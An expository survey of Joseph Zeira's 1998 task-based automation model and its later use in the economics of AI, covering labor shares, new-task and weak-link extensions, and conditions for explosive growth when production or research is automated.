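# Zeira's 1998 model of automation and its use in the economics of AI and growth

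## Zeira's model of 1998: when machines replace workers

In Zeira's model of economic growth, machines gradually take over tasks that workers used to perform, one after another. Joseph Zeira introduced it in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) to explain why firms adopt labor-saving technology in some countries but not in others, and why gaps in output per person between countries are so large and last so long. Economists applied the model to AI about twenty years later, when some of them began to treat AI as the latest stage of the automation under way since the Industrial Revolution.

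### Production functions, income shares and Kaldor's facts

A production function gives the output that an economy can make from its capital (machines, buildings, tools) and its labor. Trevor Swan, in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), and Robert Solow, in *The Theory of Economic Growth*, published in the same year, built growth models on such functions. Both worked with constant returns to scale, which means that twice the capital and twice the labor yield twice the output. Swan used the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. With a productivity term added, it reads

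Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything else that affects how productive the inputs are. One percent more capital raises output by α percent. Under competition, firms pay for each unit of capital what the last unit adds to output, which is αY/K, so the owners of K units receive αY. Capital's share of income is therefore α and labor's share is 1−α, however much capital the economy has.

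The shares stay fixed because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, equals one in this function. If capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use 1 percent more of it relative to labor, and the two changes cancel. The input that becomes cheaper loses income share if the elasticity is below one and gains share if it is above one.

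Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they infer its growth from the Solow residual, which is the growth of output minus α times the growth of capital and minus (1−α) times the growth of labor. If output and capital both grow by 3 percent, labor grows by 1 percent and α is one-third, the residual is about 1.3 percent.

In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor noted, among other regularities of modern growth, that growth rates and income shares stay fairly stable over long periods. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, put labor's average share of income at about two-thirds, both across countries and over time, with a decline in recent decades. Machines have been replacing workers throughout the period in which economists observed this stability, so a model of automation needs to explain how the two are compatible.

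### The question and its forerunners

Economists had several explanations for why poor countries fail to adopt technologies that rich ones use. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2021) mention adjustment costs, which Parente and Prescott proposed in 1994, as well as low levels of education and skill, and technologies that suit only some geographies. Zeira instead explained it with a model in which innovations reduce the labor that production needs but raise the capital it needs, so adopting them pays only where labor is expensive enough.

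Champernowne anticipated the idea in *A Dynamic Growth Model Involving A Production Function* (1961), a chapter in *The Theory of Capital*. Nakamura and Zeira credit him with the first model in which final output is made up of many tasks, each of which either labor or a machine can perform. Champernowne wanted to derive the aggregate production function from the choices of individual producers. Zeira placed a model of this kind in general equilibrium, where wages depend on how many tasks machines have taken over, and applied it to growth.

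The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk had argued along related lines in 1962 that nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones because American labor was scarce and expensive. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that most standard growth models imply the opposite. In those models technology and labor complement each other, so a shortage of workers makes new technology less valuable. He names the models of Champernowne and Zeira as an important class in which scarce labor can encourage technology, because machines in them replace workers instead of helping them.

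### How the model works

The equations below come from Zeira (2006), *Machines as Engines of Growth*, which applies the idea of the 1998 article to the growth of the world economy. Producers make one final good out of a continuum of intermediate goods, numbered i from 0 to 1:

log Y = log a + ∫₀¹ log x(i) di

The quantity of intermediate good i is x(i), and a is the economy's overall productivity. Later authors usually refer to tasks instead of intermediate goods. The equation is a Cobb-Douglas function with infinitely many inputs of equal weight, so output equals a times the geometric mean of the inputs. Buyers therefore spend the same amount on every input, whatever its price.

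There are two ways to make each good. The manual technique needs l(i) units of labor and k(i) units of capital, in the form of tools and buildings. The industrial technique needs a machine that consists of m(i) units of capital, and no labor. Let w be the wage and R the cost of using one unit of capital for one period. Firms adopt the machine if

R m(i) ≤ R k(i) + w l(i)

or, rearranged, if (m(i) − k(i)) / l(i) ≤ w/R. The left side is the additional capital that the machine requires for each worker it replaces. The right side is the price of labor relative to capital. As w/R rises, the condition holds for more goods.

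If a machine costs 11 per period and replaces one worker who uses no tools, firms buy it where the wage is 14, because it saves them 3. Where the wage is 8, they keep the worker, because the machine would add 3 to their costs. Firms in the low-wage country would make this choice even if they knew all about the machine and could import it.

Adoption in turn affects wages. Competition pushes the price of each intermediate good down to its cost. If these prices are measured in units of the final good, their logarithms must add up to log a. So when machines lower the prices of some goods and the cost of capital does not change, the prices of the goods workers still make must rise, and wages rise with them.

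With the same numbers, suppose that the two countries differ only in productivity, with a at 14 in one and 8 in the other, that one worker makes one unit of any good, and that capital costs the same in both. Without machines, the wage equals a. Machines that cost 11 then become available for half of all goods. Firms in the productive country adopt them, and the wage w rises until the geometric mean of 11 and w is again 14, which gives a wage of 17.8. The displaced workers move to the other half of the goods, so twice as many people make each of these. Workers still earn more than before, because the supply of each machine-made good is 3.2 times its old level and each worker's product is combined with more of the other inputs.

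At a wage of 17.8, a machine that costs 15 is profitable, although it would have lost money at a wage of 14. If machines at that price make another quarter of the goods, the wage rises to 21.2, and even more expensive machines become profitable. In the country with a productivity of 8, this process never begins.

This favorable result for wages depends on the example's assumption that savers or foreign lenders supply as much capital as firms want at a constant cost. If the stock of capital were fixed, firms would bid up its price as they mechanized, and wages in the remaining tasks could fall. Acemoglu mostly holds other inputs constant, and so finds that technology in models of this type tends to reduce what an additional worker adds to output.

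### The two results of 1998

Zeira's two main results in 1998 were that only countries with high productivity adopt innovations that save labor and require capital, and that this adoption considerably amplifies productivity differences between countries. In a 1995 version of the paper, *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, Zeira had already made the point that small differences in underlying parameters can cause large and persistent differences in output.

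Both results appear in the two-country example. Productivity differs between the countries by a factor of 1.75. Once machines produce half of the goods in the richer country, its output per worker (before deducting wear on the machines) is 35.6, about 4.5 times the poorer country's 8.

Part of the amplification would occur even if both countries automated the same tasks. Suppose that both have the production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α), with the same α, and that capital moves between them until it earns the same return. Since the return is αY/K, the ratio of capital to output must then be equal in both. The more productive country has more output and therefore more capital, which raises its output further. With K/Y fixed, output per worker is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If A is twice as high in one country, its output per worker is therefore 2^(1/(1−α)) times as high, which is about 2.8 times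 if α is one-third and 8 times if α is two-thirds. In Zeira's model the more productive country also automates more tasks, which widens the gap further.

Later evidence suggests that differences in technology adoption matter a great deal, but it gives less support to Zeira's claim that wages cause those differences. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), differences in how technologies spread widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, which is 75 percent of the actual increase. Battisti, di Vaio and Zeira (2022), in *Convergence and Divergence*, found that countries' productivity tends to diverge from the global frontier. Neither finding isolates wages as the cause, and poor schooling or high adjustment costs could produce much the same pattern.

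Twenty years after the article, Nakamura and Zeira restated its main results. They wrote that adoption requires high wages, and that automation raises the demand for labor in the remaining tasks, which raises wages and makes further automation possible. Their account is consistent with the model and shows how interest had shifted from poor countries to workers.

### The restatement by Aghion, Jones and Jones

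*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, presents a simplified form of the model under Zeira's name, and many readers now know the model through that paper. In this version, output is the product of n tasks, each raised to its own exponent, and the exponents add up to one. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labor until the task is automated, and one unit of capital afterward.

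The Cobb-Douglas function follows in two steps. Firms divide capital among the automated tasks in proportion to their exponents, and divide labor among the other tasks in the same way. Each automated task then receives a fixed fraction of K and each remaining task a fixed fraction of L. Multiplying the tasks together, the exponents on K add up to α, the combined weight of the automated tasks, and those on L add up to 1−α:

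Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

The production function also includes a constant, which Aghion and colleagues leave out as unimportant. It depends on α, so it affects the level of output when automation advances, but it doesn't affect long-run growth at a given α. The exponent α has a different meaning here than in the ordinary Cobb-Douglas function. It rises whenever machines take over another task, whereas most growth models treat it as a fixed feature of technology.

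For long-run growth, Aghion and colleagues assume that the economy invests a constant fraction of its output and that A grows at a constant rate g. Capital and output then end up growing at the same rate. Growth of output per worker equals g plus α times the growth of capital per worker, and since the two growth rates are equal,

growth of output per worker = g / (1−α)

The factor 1/(1−α) is a multiplier. A productivity gain raises output, and part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. These rounds add up to 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1−α). The same factor was the exponent in the comparison between countries.

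| Weight of automated tasks, α | Long-run growth per worker if g = 1% | Output gap from a twofold productivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| 1/2 | 2% | 4 |
| 2/3 | 3% | 8 |
| 9/10 | 10% | 1,024 |

If TFP grows 1 percent a year, raising α from one-third to two-thirds doubles long-run growth from 1.5 to 3 percent. The formula breaks down at α = 1, and the literature on explosive growth starts with values of α near 1.

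This growth formula comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, although later writers often attribute it to "the Zeira model". Their restatement also drops the part of the model that answered Zeira's original question. It assumes that machines cost the same in every task and leaves out firms' choice of whether to use them. In their more general version, Aghion and colleagues assume that firms use capital wherever they can. That is a reasonable shortcut for an economy at the technological frontier, but it removes the explanation for why one country automates and another does not.

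### Where the model conflicts with the evidence

Aghion and colleagues note that their simplified model conflicts with Kaldor's facts. If automation has advanced since the Industrial Revolution, α should have risen, raising both capital's share and the growth rate. Neither rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century.

Nakamura and Zeira name two shortcomings of the 1998 model. It implies a Solow residual of zero and a labor share that falls to zero in the long run. Labor's share falls because spending is equal on every intermediate good. If manual production needs no tools, the share equals the fraction of goods that workers still make, and that fraction shrinks toward zero. Later authors fixed this by adding a supply of new tasks for workers or tasks that are hard to replace.

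Growth accounting leaves no residual in Zeira's model if every machine worth using is already available. The next good to switch from workers to machines is then one for which the machine costs exactly as much as the workers it replaces. The switch by itself saves nothing, so output grows only by what the additional capital earns, and growth accounting attributes all of this growth to capital. In actual data the residual is positive. Aghion and colleagues include a residual in their version of the model by assumption, as the growth rate g.

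### Zeira's own extension of 2006

In the 1998 article, Zeira took the arrival of new machines as given. In the 2006 paper, he let invention respond to demand. Inventing costs nothing in the basic version, and a machine appears as soon as firms want to buy it. Some jobs, such as those of an engineer or a chief executive, are very hard to mechanize, so m(i), the capital that the machine for good i requires, rises without limit as i approaches 1. The average of log m(i) over all goods is still finite. Zeira calls this average log b, so b is the geometric mean of m(i). If the average were infinite, growth would stop at some level of output, as Zeira (2005) explained in a draft of the paper.

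Growth continues forever if

a > b(1+ρ)

where a is again overall productivity and ρ is the rate of time preference, the rate at which households discount future well-being. (Several later papers use the letter ρ for a parameter of substitution between tasks, which has nothing to do with this one.) The condition has a simple derivation. As wages rise without limit, machines come to make nearly everything, and the prices of all goods can only add up correctly if the gross return on capital, R, approaches a/b. Households with the logarithmic preferences that Zeira assumes let their consumption grow by the factor R/(1+ρ) each period. Long-run growth per period is therefore a/(b(1+ρ)) − 1, which is positive exactly when the condition holds.

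In an ordinary growth model, the return on capital keeps falling as capital accumulates, and growth ends unless TFP grows. In Zeira's model, the return never falls below a/b, because additional capital goes into tasks that had no machines before rather than into those that already had them. Zeira considers a ρ of 3 reasonable for a period of thirty years. If a/b is 6, output then grows by half each period, or about 1.4 percent a year. If a/b is 4 or less, industrialization stops.

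Monopoly profits weaken the incentive to mechanize in Zeira's model because they come at the expense of wages, whereas in other models where capital alone sustains growth, higher profits encourage investment. If producers keep a share z of their revenue as profit, a(1−z) replaces a in the condition. Two competing producers of each good would keep half, so the economy that grew with a/b at 6 would now have an effective a/b of 3 and stagnate.

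Zeira used these results to suggest two possible triggers of the Industrial Revolution: the rise in productivity after Europeans reached America and the collapse of feudal monopolies. He described both suggestions as very preliminary. The model also produces gaps between countries, because a region that satisfies the condition grows without end while one that falls just short of it stagnates. Citing Angus Maddison's historical estimates, Zeira noted that income per person rose by 60 percent between 1500 and 1820 in Western Europe, its offshoots and Japan, but by only 7 percent in the rest of the world, so the regions already differed when industrialization began.

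In the basic version of 2006, labor's share of income still falls to zero, which Zeira acknowledged contradicts two centuries of data. He therefore added a second sector that always needs workers, made up of services such as education, the arts and personal care. As machines make goods cheaper, workers move into services, and labor's share settles at a positive level. If services make up two-thirds of consumption and ρ is 3, that level is 60 percent, close to the share economists observe. This figure depends on the assumption that machines never help produce services.

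## How later models kept labor's share from vanishing, 2016 to 2024

Zeira's 1998 model could not explain why growth and income shares stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century while automation advanced. In 2006 Zeira addressed this by adding a service sector that could not be automated, but that assumption is hard to defend when software already does some service work. Economists who returned to the model from 2016 onward mostly allowed automation throughout the economy and looked for something else that keeps labor's share of income from shrinking. Some pointed to the creation of new tasks, and others to the rising price of whatever machines cannot yet do.

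### New tasks for workers

In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) let inventors choose between research to automate existing tasks and research to create new tasks in which workers have an advantage over machines.

In the published version, *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018), tasks lie on a line, and production at any time uses those between N−1 and N. Machines can perform tasks up to a point I, and workers perform the rest. The higher a task's number, the more productive workers are at it relative to machines, so people initially perform the new tasks added at the top of the range. Automation raises I, and the creation of tasks raises N. Because the range always has a length of one, each new task replaces the oldest.

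Suppose that inventors have automated every task up to I = 10.4 and that the newest task is N = 11. Production uses the tasks between 10 and 11, so machines perform 40 percent of them. Some years later, inventors have automated everything up to 10.9 and created new tasks up to 11.5. Production now uses the tasks between 10.5 and 11.5, and machines still perform 40 percent of them. In the Cobb-Douglas case, capital's share is 40 percent at both dates, even though half of the old tasks have disappeared. Output per worker has risen because workers have moved to tasks in which they are more productive.

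Automation by itself lowers wages by taking tasks away from workers (the displacement effect) and raises them by cutting costs, which increases output and the demand for labor in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). The average wage equals labor's share of income times output per worker. If automation lowers labor's share from 60 to 57 percent, the wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than 5.3 percent. If the machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, output hardly grows and the wage falls by nearly 5 percent. Wages recover in the long run if people save enough to bring the cost of capital back to its old level. New tasks raise output and labor's share, so they raise wages immediately.

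Acemoglu and Restrepo derive the equal pace of automation (I) and new task creation (N) from the profits of inventors. When automation runs ahead, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and producing with labor becomes cheaper. The next machine then saves its users less, while a new task for workers becomes more profitable, so inventors shift their efforts from automation to new tasks.

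This correction fails if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run. Creating new tasks for workers is then never profitable, and machines end up doing every task. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent, the correction is only partial, and the economy settles at a lower labor share. The model thus explains how a stable share could have come about, but it does not imply that the share will remain stable.

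Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how well new tasks had kept up with automation in the United States. They measured labor demand by total wages per capita, which equal output per capita times labor's share. They removed the changes in labor's share that came from shifts between industries and from changes in wages relative to the cost of capital, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 for the latter. They attributed the rest to changes in the mix of tasks. They counted a negative remainder in an industry over a five-year period as displacement by machines, and a positive one as reinstatement, their term for the effect of new tasks.

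| Effect on US labor demand, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |

Displacement and reinstatement almost exactly offset each other before 1987, as the theory requires. After 1987, displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over thirty years, and slower productivity growth made up for less of the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement accelerated especially strongly in manufacturing.

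These figures are indirect, since nobody counted the tasks. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the figures show only the difference between the two. Anything else that lowers labor's share is also counted as displacement. Nakamura and Zeira suggest weaker unions and greater monopoly power as reasons for the recent decline.

### Tasks as weak links

William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of GDP, while sectors with slow productivity growth take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It arises when buyers respond weakly to prices. If food becomes 10 percent cheaper and people buy only 5 percent more of it, they spend less on food.

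Aghion and colleagues explored the possibility that automation drives this process. They replaced the Cobb-Douglas function of their simplified Zeira model with one in which tasks are weak links:

Y = A [∫₀¹ X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here X(i) is the quantity of task i, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, this elasticity is below one, and a shortage of one task limits output however plentiful the others are.

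Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines perform. Each of these tasks uses K/β units of capital, and each remaining task uses L/(1−β) units of labor. Substituting these quantities gives

Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Under competition, the incomes of capital and labor are proportional to the two terms in the brackets, so

capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) (K/L)^ρ

More automation raises the first factor, as in Zeira's model. More capital per worker lowers the second because ρ is negative. As capital accumulates, the products of machines become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The table shows the results for ρ = −1 (an elasticity of one-half) and A = 1.

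| | β | K/L | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| After automation | 0.6 | 2 | 0.53 | 2.94 | 1.38 |
| After capital has grown as well | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1/3 | 4.17 | 2.78 |

Automation alone raises output by 10 percent and lowers the wage by 22 percent. Once capital per worker grows to 4.5, labor's share returns to two-thirds, and the wage is 56 percent above its starting level.

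In this model, automation works as if it made each worker more productive and each unit of capital less productive, which Aghion and colleagues call labor-augmenting and capital-depleting. This happens because automation spreads a given stock of capital over more tasks and concentrates the workforce on fewer. For ρ = −1, capital enters the production function as K/β² and labor as L/(1−β)². When β rises from 0.5 to 0.6, each worker counts for 56 percent more and each unit of capital for 31 percent less. With an elasticity of substitution above one, these effects would be reversed.

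Aghion and colleagues used this property to reconcile steady growth with almost complete automation. In one of their simulations, workers perform every task at first, and machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. With ρ = −1, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year is enough for long-run growth of 2 percent. Machines would perform 63 percent of tasks after one century and 95 percent after three. Capital's share rises from zero and levels off at about one-third. Workers still receive about two-thirds of income when almost every task is automated, because the few tasks they perform are essential and expensive.

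The result depends on special assumptions, as Aghion and colleagues point out. They assume a path of automation instead of deriving it from anyone's decisions. The result also requires that automation not be too fast relative to investment. Capital's share settles at (K/Y)^ρ, and K/Y settles at s/(g+δ), where s is the fraction of output invested, g is the growth rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If s is 24 percent, g is 2 percent and δ is 6 percent, K/Y is 3, and for ρ = −1 capital's share is one-third. If automation were so fast that investment could not keep K/Y above 1, capital would become the scarce input, and its share would approach 100 percent.

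The most restrictive assumption is that A stays constant, so that automation is the only form of technological progress. Machines also improve at tasks they already help perform, as when farmers replaced the plow with the tractor and later guided their tractors by GPS. In a further simulation, Aghion and colleagues let A grow by 2 percent a year and made automation advance at exactly the pace that holds capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerated because, with constant shares and a constant workforce, output grows at the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of capital, and β keeps rising. The simulation reproduces the stable shares that Kaldor described but not the stable growth. They came closer to US experience by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years without it, a pattern they imposed to resemble the data.

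### Better machines in tasks already automated

Aghion and colleagues noticed one way to keep labor's share from vanishing. If machines improved at exactly the rate at which automation depletes capital, the two effects would cancel and growth would be balanced. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, pursued the idea with Xiaojie Liu in an article published in final form in 2024. An earlier draft, *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Jones and Liu 2022), began from the puzzle that engines, electrification and computers are all improvements in capital, yet Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that balanced growth requires technological progress to act, for the economy as a whole, as if it only made workers more productive.

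In their model the elasticity between tasks is again below one, and workers never become better at any given task. Inventors can automate more tasks, which raises β, or improve the machines in tasks that are already automated. If z(i) measures the quality of the machine for task i, that task's share of GDP is 1/z(i). A better machine produces more, but its product becomes so much cheaper that spending on it falls. Adding up the automated tasks gives

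capital share = β/Z

where Z is the harmonic average of the z(i). With β at 0.5 and Z at 1.5, capital's share is one-third. Raising β to 0.6 increases the share to 40 percent, and raising Z to 1.8 brings it back to one-third. Jones and Liu call this a "tug of war". As long as β and Z grow at the same rate, the shares stay constant, and output per worker grows because workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

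The harmonic average also helps explain why computers have raised overall productivity less than their speed would suggest. In an economy with two equally important groups of automated tasks, each with a z of 1.5, making z a thousand times higher in one group only doubles Z, because the less productive machines hold the average down. Jones and Liu add that spending on computers has still held up, unlike spending on food, and they attribute this to the new tasks that computers keep taking over.

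In their model, a slowdown in the improvement of machines lowers both labor's share and the growth rate, even if automation does not speed up and new tasks keep appearing. This is another possible explanation for recent US history, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounting cannot rule it out because it does not measure the quality of machines separately.

In a fuller version of the model, firms choose how much to spend on each kind of research, and their choices produce balanced growth. This balance is still fragile because it requires the average quality of machines to stop rising eventually. β cannot exceed one, so Z cannot exceed 3 if capital's share is to stay at one-third. If quality kept rising, capital's share would fall toward zero, and workers would receive almost all income.

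### Where the repairs conflict

Nakamura and Zeira found an obstacle to combining new tasks with weak links. In their model, which keeps every old task and adds new ones, producers take up the additional tasks only if the elasticity of substitution is above one, whereas the weak-link models require it to be below one.

If one worker divides her time equally among T tasks, her output is T^((1−ρ)/ρ). When ρ is 0.5, an elasticity of 2, doubling the number of tasks doubles her output because variety is useful in itself. When ρ is −1, doubling the number of tasks cuts her output to a quarter because she must do the added tasks too before anything is finished, so no producer would adopt them.

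Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by keeping the number of tasks constant. A producer in their model replaces an old task with a newer version in which labor is more productive, and the replacement can be profitable at any elasticity.

Nakamura and Zeira object that tasks do not disappear in this way. They argue that when the elasticity is above one, firms gain from using every task ever invented, so they have no reason to drop any. They also interpret tasks as a society's needs, which grow in number but rarely vanish. People still grow wheat, barley, olives and figs, travel, and go to the theater.

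The argument about profits is valid within the model it comes from, but it does not refute Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose model does not need an elasticity above one. The historical argument depends on what counts as a task. People still need transport, but driving a team of horses has nearly vanished as a job. Most of this literature defines a task as a step in production, and by that definition old tasks do disappear.

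Nakamura and Zeira's own model keeps labor's share positive in a different way. Each further task needs a more expensive machine, and with an elasticity above one, buyers turn away from expensive inputs, so each newly automated task adds less to capital's share than the one before. If ρ is 0.5 and the cost of using a machine for task j is 3(1+j)², then capital's share is (1/3)(1 − 1/(1+M)) when machines perform all tasks up to M. This share is one-sixth at M = 1 and 30 percent at M = 9, and it never reaches one-third. Wages must keep rising to make ever more expensive machines worthwhile, which requires the number of tasks performed by workers to grow faster than the number performed by machines. Nakamura and Zeira conclude from this that unemployment caused by automation eventually falls to zero.

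Nakamura and Zeira assume the ceiling on capital's share rather than derive it. If machines in the example became two-thirds cheaper, the ceiling would rise from one-third to 100 percent. They argue that costs cannot fall that far, because labor's share would then vanish, contrary to their assumption. This argument is circular when applied to the future, and they advise caution about the prediction for that reason.

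Cheaper or better machines lower labor's share in Nakamura and Zeira's model but raise it in Jones and Liu's, because the models differ in the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge estimates of about 0.9 for tasks within industries, but argue that the elasticity for the whole economy should be higher.

Labor's share depends on which tasks firms choose to automate as well as on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In *Understanding Growth Through Automation*, Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) assume that tasks cannot replace one another at all and that no new ones appear. When capital becomes cheaper, firms respond only by automating more tasks. If the amounts of capital that tasks require follow a power law, this response alone gives the whole economy a Cobb-Douglas production function with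 constant shares. The elasticity between capital and labor is then one, even though the elasticity between tasks is zero.

Drozd and colleagues regard the creation of new tasks as too specific an explanation for the stability of labor's share. In their model, the share stays stable if machines improve equally across all tasks, because savings in already automated tasks offset the displacement of workers. Labor's share falls when progress is concentrated in tasks that firms are about to automate, where machines are barely cheaper than workers. They suspect that information technology concentrates progress in this way, because chips and software let manufacturers build complex machines in fewer steps.

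## What happens if research or all work is automated, 2017 to 2026

The models described so far concern the production of goods and services. Machines also do part of research, such as analyzing data, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes, and Aghion and colleagues extended the task model to the production of ideas. They wrote the idea production function, which gives the yearly increase in productivity, Ȧ, as

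Ȧ = A^φ [∫₀¹ X(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Here X(i) is the quantity of research task i, which either researchers or capital can perform. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below one, the economy needs more and more research to keep A growing at the same rate. Each time A doubles, the research needed is multiplied by 1.4 if φ is 0.5, and by 8 if φ is −2.

If research tasks are weak links (ρ below zero), automating some of them once and then stopping raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, as long as φ is below one. The remaining human tasks limit total research input. If ρ = −1 and people still do one-tenth of research tasks, unlimited capital can raise research input to at most 100 times what the same researchers would provide without machines.

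Continued automation has a lasting effect because it concentrates researchers on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks every year, with ρ = −1 and φ = 0.5, productivity grows by 4 percent a year in the long run with a constant number of researchers. Without automation, productivity growth would fade toward zero unless the number of researchers kept rising.

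### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Other writers use "explosive" more loosely, for growth about ten times as fast as today's.

A Type I explosion follows if machines perform every task in the production of goods. Output is then Y = AK, and labor no longer limits it. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, capital wears out at rate δ and A grows at rate g, then

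growth of output = g + sA − δ

If s is 24 percent, δ is 6 percent, g is 2 percent and A is one-third when automation is complete, output grows by 4 percent a year at first. After 35 years, A has doubled and output grows by 12 percent a year. After 70 years, the growth rate is 28 percent.

Automating all of research can have a stronger effect. The idea production function becomes Ȧ = K A^φ, and better ideas raise output, which pays for more capital, which produces more ideas. Replacing K with A gives a simpler equation with the same behavior:

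Ȧ = A^(1+φ)

If φ is positive, A becomes infinite at t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting value of A. With φ = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, this happens at t = 2. A reaches 4 at t = 1, 16 at t = 1.5 and 400 at t = 1.9. The equation does not specify a unit of time, so t = 2 does not mean two years. In the full model, capital takes time to build up, but A still becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is positive, even if only people produce goods.

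### Explosive growth with partial automation

An explosion does not require complete automation if tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, as in the simplified Zeira model. Let output be Y = A K^α L^(1−α), and let new ideas depend on capital with the exponent α_R, the weight of the automated research tasks. With a constant population, Aghion and colleagues found that a Type II explosion occurs if

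α_R / ((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1

The left side measures the strength of a feedback loop. A 1 percent increase in A eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1−α) percent, because higher output pays for more investment. A 1 percent increase in capital raises A by α_R/(1−φ) percent. If α, α_R and φ are all one-half, a 1 percent gain in A raises capital by 2 percent, which raises A by a further 2 percent, so each round is larger than the last. Growth settles at a constant rate if the product of the two effects is exactly one, and fades if it is less than one.

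| φ | Research needed for the same growth after A doubles | Automation needed if α = α_R | α_R needed if α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | more than 1/3 | more than 1/3 |
| 0 | 2 times | more than 1/2 | more than 2/3 |
| −1 | 4 times | more than 2/3 | impossible |
| −2 | 8 times | more than 3/4 | impossible |

The last column shows that if α stays at one-third and φ is −0.5 or lower, growth does not explode even when machines do all research. Trammell and Korinek's 2023 literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, similarly concludes that automating research alone might not dramatically raise growth, while automating production alone would.

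When tasks are weak links, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, partial automation cannot make growth explode. The tasks people still perform limit research input, so growth explodes only if machines eventually perform every task. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is one, enough capital makes up for any shortage of labor, and research input can grow without limit while people still perform some tasks. Most models that explain the stability of labor's share assume weak links, so the Cobb-Douglas condition for an explosion is easier to meet than the condition those models imply.

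The published proof of the condition, by Aghion and colleagues, had an error in its last step. It tried to show, through a chain of inequalities, that the growth rate of A must exceed a rising power of A. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, noticed the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the result stood. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he had always suspected there was a cleaner proof and considered the problem an excellent test for AI models. He got a cleaner proof from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on December 13, 2025.

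That proof replaces capital with k = K^(1−α) and productivity with a = A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns from both equations. Apart from constants and the wear on capital, they become

k̇ = a^n and ȧ = k^m, where n = 1/(1−φ) and m = α_R/(1−α)

Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that k^(m+1) ends up proportional to a^(n+1). The growth of a is therefore proportional to a raised to the power m(n+1)/(m+1). As in the simpler equation above, a becomes infinite at a finite date if this exponent exceeds one, which happens exactly when mn, the left side of the condition, exceeds one. Wear on capital can delay the explosion but not prevent it.

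### Objections and replies

Some essential work may resist automation, and when tasks are weak links, even a small amount of such work limits growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that these bottlenecks do not overturn their results if automation advances fast enough. Speed matters because the ceiling on research rises as humans do a smaller share of the tasks. With ρ = −1, reducing that share from one-tenth to one-hundredth raises the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 times the unaided level.

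Ideas may also become harder to find, and Aghion and colleagues consider two possible reasons. One is that human researchers need to learn more and more before they can add anything new. AI would help with this, since an AI system might master far more of what is already known. The other is that the easiest discoveries come first, in which case AI would face the same shrinking supply of ideas.

In reply, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown, and finds that the software has probably improved faster. If so, AI systems that improve AI software could overcome the diminishing returns. The comparison may be too favorable, because researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments, which may account for some of the progress.

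Physical laws may limit an essential input no matter how intelligent machines become. Computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient and have limited room to improve further. Aghion and colleagues examine an AI system that improves itself until its intelligence is unlimited. Output then explodes only if physical tasks are inessential, which they consider implausible, or if the system also greatly speeds up progress in those tasks.

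Physical limits rule out infinite output, but output could grow a great deal before reaching them. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) cites estimates that the world's computers can together perform at most 10^21 operations per second and that this capacity could reach 10^54 in the long run, which leaves room for about 110 doublings.

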